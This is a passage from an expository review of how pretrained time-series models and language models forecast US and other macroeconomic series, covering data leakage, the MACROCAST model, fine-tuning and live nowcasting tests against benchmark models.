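Chronos-2 had the lowest median error at every horizon, with errors 5.5% below the AR(1)'s one month ahead and 2.1% below at 12 months. The newer versions of Chronos and Moirai were better than the older versions throughout. The first-generation models were about as accurate as the Bayesian VAR and the factor model, but less reliable. Lag-Llama's error on one series was seven times the AR(1)'s.

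For short series, the most relevant comparison is with networks that had no pretraining. On its worst series, the small local network's error was 91% larger than the AR(1)'s, while Chronos-2's error was 10% larger on its own worst series. The local network did worst on series that behave almost like random walks. Carriero and colleagues also trained DeepAR on all of the roughly 120 economic series at once, but this was not enough to make it more accurate overall than the local network. Pretraining on millions of mostly unrelated series was enough for Chronos-2 to do better.

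The first-generation models and the Bayesian VAR made their largest errors on different series. One month ahead, the correlation between the error ratios of TimesFM and the Bayesian VAR across the 120 series was only 0.07. The researchers therefore forecast with the VAR, used a pretrained model to forecast the VAR's errors, and added the two forecasts. This lowered TimesFM's median error ratio at one month from 1.014 to 0.980 and its highest from 1.482 to 1.150. By 12 months ahead, the combination was no better than the VAR alone.

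### Two kinds of data leakage

A pretrained model may have been trained on data from the period used to test it, a problem that classical models mostly avoid. A forecaster can estimate an AR(1) using only data through 2007. The weights of a network trained in 2024 may already reflect what happened in 2008, even if the forecaster gives it only data through 2007. Carriero and colleagues found that the listed training data for three of their models include many of the test series.

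To test how much such hindsight improves forecasts, they estimated the Bayesian VAR and the factor model on all the data up to December 2022 and then repeated the forecasts for 1985 to 2019. Both models now beat the AR(1) on almost every series at every horizon and were clearly better than TimesFM and Moirai. If linear models gain this much from future data, a pretrained model's advantage of a few percent in a historical test could be entirely due to leakage.

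TimesFM's results on housing are suspicious. Twelve months ahead, its median error on housing series was 45% lower than the AR(1)'s, largely because it predicted the collapse of 2007 to 2009. The test cannot show whether TimesFM picked up a pattern that the other models missed or had learned from data on the collapse itself.

Chronos-2 is less exposed to this problem because M4 is the only source of economic data on its training list. But some of M4's anonymous macroeconomic series may be US series that also appear in FRED-MD. The German test is safer because M4 ended in 2018 and the test's forecasts began in 2021.

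The second kind of leakage comes from data revisions. A network pretrained on revised series has learned how the final figures move, even if the forecaster uses the right data vintage as input. Revisions to US GDP growth average more than one percentage point at an annual rate.

Leakage could explain some very good results on short series. *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models* (Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga, 2025) forecasts annual GDP growth for New Zealand and three of its sectors one quarter ahead. Each series has only 101 quarters, from 1999 to 2024. A medium-sized version of Moirai had an average absolute error of 0.48 percentage points on national GDP growth, against 1.44 for the last-value forecast and 1.49 for ARIMA.

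An error two-thirds smaller than repeating the last value gives would be extraordinary for any GDP forecast. The advantage was just as large in 2020 to 2022, when most of the movements came from lockdowns that no model could have predicted from past GDP growth.

Jetwiriyanon and colleagues also compared Moirai with the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's models, which use hundreds of indicators. For 2009 to 2019, Moirai's root mean squared error was 0.27, against 0.49 for the bank's boosted trees and 0.63 for its factor model. The researchers accept that the series may have been in Moirai's training data. They also warn about comparing forecasts based on different data vintages, and the bank's forecasts used the figures available at the time. The study is therefore weak evidence that pretrained models can forecast a small economy's GDP this well.

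**The BIS model.** The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, built its BISTRO model by training an existing transformer further on the bank's macroeconomic data. *MACROCAST* (2026), a second paper by Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, reports that BISTRO correctly anticipated that the inflation surge of 2021 would persist. It adds that models of this kind do not rule out both forms of leakage, so this success is also hard to interpret.

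Forecasters can avoid both problems by training a model only on data published by the forecast date, or by testing an existing model on figures that nobody has published yet.

### MACROCAST

MACROCAST takes the first approach. Carriero and colleagues pretrain it only on simulated series, then readjust it for each forecast date using only data published by then.

This would take far too long with a network the size of Chronos-2, so they use one with about a million weights. It is a recurrent network like DeepAR, with a state H that it updates each month:

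H(t) = A(x(t)) × H(t−1) + B(x(t)) × x(t)

Here x(t) is the new data, and the matrices A and B depend on it. Because the update is linear in H, a computer can calculate all the states in parallel, and the amount of computation grows in proportion to the length of the series. With attention between individual months, it would grow with the square of the length. The network reads the history and the forecast months in several alternating stages, each starting from the final state of the one before. It returns nine quantiles, and the median is the point forecast.

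The researchers pretrain the network on about ten million artificial series. Some combine trends and seasonal patterns, while others contain jumps, spikes, smooth random curves or a slow return to a mean that sometimes shifts. In each training step the network forecasts the hidden end of a series, between 1 and 60 periods ahead. Pretraining takes about 28 hours on one GPU and is done only once.

**Refitting for each vintage.** At every forecast date, they take the version of FRED-MD published that month and estimate several classical models on it. They then use these models to simulate 2,100 artificial histories of the US economy, each with 400 months and 126 variables:

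| Source of the simulated histories | Number | Pattern it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks of real months in random order | 900 | Patterns that the models may miss |
| Autoregressions with two lags | 400 | Persistence of each series |
| Bayesian VARs on groups of variables | 300 | Effects of one variable on another |
| Factor model | 300 | Common movements |
| Bayesian VAR on all variables | 200 | Effects across the whole economy |

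The network trains on random 240-month extracts from these histories for about nine minutes. The whole update, including the simulations, takes less than 45.

The 2,100 histories contain 840,000 simulated months, but for the first forecast date they are all based on fewer than 500 real ones. Simulation adds no information about the economy, but it exposes the network to many economies that could plausibly have produced the published data. The network has to forecast each one without knowing which model generated it. The result is probably similar to averaging the forecasts of several models, which has worked well since the first M-competition.

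Carriero and colleagues forecast 123 monthly US series on every date from August 1999 to December 2024. They gave all the models the data as first published and compared the forecasts with the figures available about six months after the month being forecast. They left out forecasts for January to June 2020, so the results don't show how the models would have performed at the start of the pandemic.

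The table gives the median ratio of forecast error to the error of an AR(1). "Current month" refers to an estimate for the month in which the forecaster is working, which has no official figures yet.

| Model | Current month | 1 month ahead | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian VAR | 1.007 | 0.991 | 1.017 | 1.013 | 1.019 | 1.029 |
| Factor model | 0.977 | 0.979 | 1.004 | 1.005 | 1.004 | 1.007 |
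| Moirai 2 | 0.984 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.002 | 1.001 | 1.003 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.952 | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| MACROCAST | 0.959 | 0.971 | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

MACROCAST's typical error was 2.9% lower than the AR(1)'s one month ahead and 0.5% lower at 12 months. Its lead over Chronos-2 was 0.6% at one month and 0.1% at 12. On 18 headline indicators, Chronos-2 had the lower median error at every horizon except one month, when the two were almost equal.

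MACROCAST's clearest strength was consistency. It beat the AR(1) on 86% of the series one month ahead and on about 75% at 12 months, while the Bayesian VAR did so on 53% and 17%. At one month, MACROCAST's error was more than 10% above the AR(1)'s on only about 1% of the series. Its gain was statistically significant for more than half of the series at only one future horizon, one month ahead.

Chronos-2 did worse here than in the earlier comparison on revised data. Its median ratio at one month was 0.977, compared with 0.945 earlier, and its lead over the factor model shrank from 2% to 0.2%. Leakage may have helped it in the earlier test, and revised data may have helped it more than it helped the factor model. But the two tests also cover different periods, so the comparison is only suggestive.

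### Where MACROCAST gained and lost

The next table breaks the median ratios down by type of series.

| Series | Bayesian VAR, 3 months | Chronos-2, 3 months | MACROCAST, 3 months | Bayesian VAR, 12 months | Chronos-2, 12 months | MACROCAST, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output and income | 1.030 | 0.999 | 0.986 | 1.029 | 1.008 | 0.998 |
| Labour market | 0.977 | 0.956 | 0.957 | 1.038 | 0.991 | 0.971 |
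| Consumption and inventories | 0.998 | 1.005 | 0.998 | 1.014 | 1.003 | 0.999 |
| Housing | 0.908 | 0.841 | 0.959 | 1.034 | 0.762 | 0.921 |
| Money and credit | 1.020 | 0.993 | 0.987 | 1.031 | 0.992 | 0.994 |
| Interest and exchange rates | 1.082 | 0.993 | 0.973 | 1.095 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Stock market | 1.060 | 1.008 | 1.000 | 1.068 | 1.006 | 0.994 |

The largest single gain was on payroll employment, where MACROCAST's error was 25% lower than the AR(1)'s one month ahead, 15% lower at six months and 10% lower at 12. Two classical models, the Bayesian VAR and the factor model, also had lower payroll errors than the AR(1) at one month, by 14% and 13%, but their advantage had gone by 12 months. On the unemployment rate, MACROCAST was only 4% better than the AR(1) one month ahead, while Chronos-2 and the Bayesian VAR were both 19% better.

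Chronos-2 did best on housing, where its advantage grew from 12% at one month to 24% at 12 months. Housing cycles last for years, and an AR(1) cannot represent them well. Chronos-2 may have learned such cycles from its much larger training set, or M4 may have contained US housing data.

For interest and exchange rates, MACROCAST had a median ratio of 0.983 one month ahead, against 1.001 for Chronos-2, 1.059 for the factor model and 1.090 for the Bayesian VAR. Monthly averaging probably does not explain the gain, because the AR(1) forecasts monthly changes and so already captures most of the artificial pattern that averaging creates. But the group mixes interest rates with currencies, so its median does not show that any exchange rate is predictable. The gain was much larger, at 14%, for the federal funds rate, which the Federal Reserve often moves in steps in the same direction for months.

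No model reliably beat the AR(1) on the stock market. MACROCAST matched it at one and three months (a ratio of 1.000), and Carriero and colleagues consider its gains at longer horizons negligible. For consumer and producer prices, MACROCAST was 4% better than the AR(1) at one month, but only about 0.2% better after that.

The gains also depended on the period. MACROCAST's lead was widest around the 2001 recession and the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, mainly on employment, unemployment and the federal funds rate. In the calm years between, the AR(1) was hard to beat and sometimes better. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues found a similar pattern for nonlinear models, whose advantage rose with economic uncertainty.

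Most of MACROCAST's 14% advantage on the federal funds rate comes from 2008 and 2009, when it won decisively as the Federal Reserve cut rates. It lost substantially in 2022 and 2023, when the Federal Reserve raised rates along a steady path that an AR(1) could follow. It also fell behind on unemployment between 2022 and 2024. A forecaster who adopted the model in 2022 because of its long-run record would have done worse on both series.

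Carriero and colleagues both built MACROCAST and chose the benchmarks for this test. They kept the simulation settings fixed instead of tuning them, which limits the risk of fitting the model to the test. But they designed MACROCAST after years of comparing models on the same database, so some knowledge of the outcomes may have influenced the design. Such hindsight gives much less of an advantage than training on the outcomes would, but MACROCAST's lead over Chronos-2 is also very small.

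### Training a pretrained model further on economic data

Fine-tuning a pretrained model, which means training it further on the series of interest, can make its forecasts worse. In a study summarised in the MACROCAST paper, Pablo Guerron-Quintana and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Chronos-2 on a short sample from FRED-MD. The fine-tuned model forecast worse than the original for most combinations of variable and horizon. They concluded that it had overfitted the sample and lost some of the general knowledge from its pretraining.

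This is plausible because FRED-MD has only about 126 series of 800 months each, or 100,000 observations, while Chronos-2 has 1,200 weights per observation. Carriero and colleagues had already found only marginal gains from fine-tuning TimesFM and Moirai on the same database. Sprangers and colleagues trained N-HiTS networks on simulated series, and further training on real series also hurt their forecasts when those series were short.

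With much more data, fine-tuning can work well. Ansari and colleagues tested Chronos-2 on river flow in 1,582 German catchments, with up to 30 years of daily data for each, or about 17 million observations. Without extra training it was clearly less accurate than a group of specialised recurrent networks, but after fine-tuning it matched them.

MACROCAST avoids part of the problem because it is 120 times smaller than Chronos-2 and trains on many simulated histories instead of a single real one. But the main results don't include the same network without the refitting, so they can't show how much the refitting contributes.

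Guerron-Quintana and colleagues also compared the original Chronos-2 with Bayesian VARs on small, medium and large sets of US variables. Chronos-2 was more accurate on average, especially in crises, when relationships estimated on calm years stop holding. This agrees with the results on the 120 series, but here too it is uncertain what the model had learned before the test.

### Language models and live tests

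Chatbots such as ChatGPT can also make economic forecasts, but leakage is even harder to rule out for them because their training text from the internet includes news reports of past inflation and employment figures. Miguel Faria-e-Castro and Fernando Leibovici reported in 2024 that a language model's inflation forecasts had smaller squared errors than those in the Survey of Professional Forecasters at most horizons. The model may have reproduced some of the figures from its training data.

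Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, avoid this by testing language models only on figures that the agencies had not yet published. Over six months, they asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3 for hourly estimates of 16 US indicators, including GDP, consumer prices, payrolls and home sales. All four models could search the web. They were released in 2025 and are now at least a generation old. The estimates for each month began in its last week and stopped when the official figure came out.

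As a check, the researchers let the models keep producing estimates for five days after a release. The estimates quickly moved to the published figure, which showed that the models could find it once it was available. A test on past releases would have measured this ability to find published figures instead of the ability to forecast.

The main score uses the stock market's reaction to each release. Let S be the gap between the published figure and the median forecast of economists surveyed by Bloomberg, divided by its usual size. From past releases the researchers estimated how strongly share prices react to each indicator:

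r = β × S + u

Here r is the change in share prices from 5 minutes before the release to 30 minutes after it. A language model's estimate implies its own value for S, and therefore a predicted reaction. The score compares its squared errors with those of the Bloomberg consensus, which implies no surprise and so a predicted reaction of zero:

score = (SS of the consensus − SS of the model) / (SS of the consensus + SS of the model)

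SS is the sum of squared errors over all releases. If prices rise by 0.4% and the model's estimate implied a rise of 0.2%, the squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, and the score for that release alone is 0.6. A score of zero means the model did as well as the consensus.

GPT-5, the best of the four models, tied with the consensus overall, meaning that its estimates predicted the market's reaction no better than assuming that every figure would match the economists' median forecast. Accuracy varied widely between indicators. The tie is still a good result for a general-purpose model, because the consensus combines the work of many professionals. Zhao and colleagues ran three tests and found no evidence that the models were simply copying the consensus.

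In a second measure, the researchers simulated bets in prediction markets. Every hour, each model placed one dollar on the range that contained its estimate. If a range cost 25 cents a share, a correct bet returned four dollars. Several of the models did about as well as the Federal Reserve's regional banks on GDP and the unemployment rate.

Live tests remove leakage, but they accumulate evidence slowly. Six months of testing include only six releases of each monthly indicator and no recession. The score also depends on share prices, which move for many reasons unrelated to the release, so small differences between models are hard to detect.

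The task was easier than forecasting the next year, because each estimate covered a period that was over or nearly over, and much of the relevant information was already public. A language model can find and combine such information quickly. The test doesn't show whether it could forecast inflation or output 12 months ahead, before most of the relevant events have happened.
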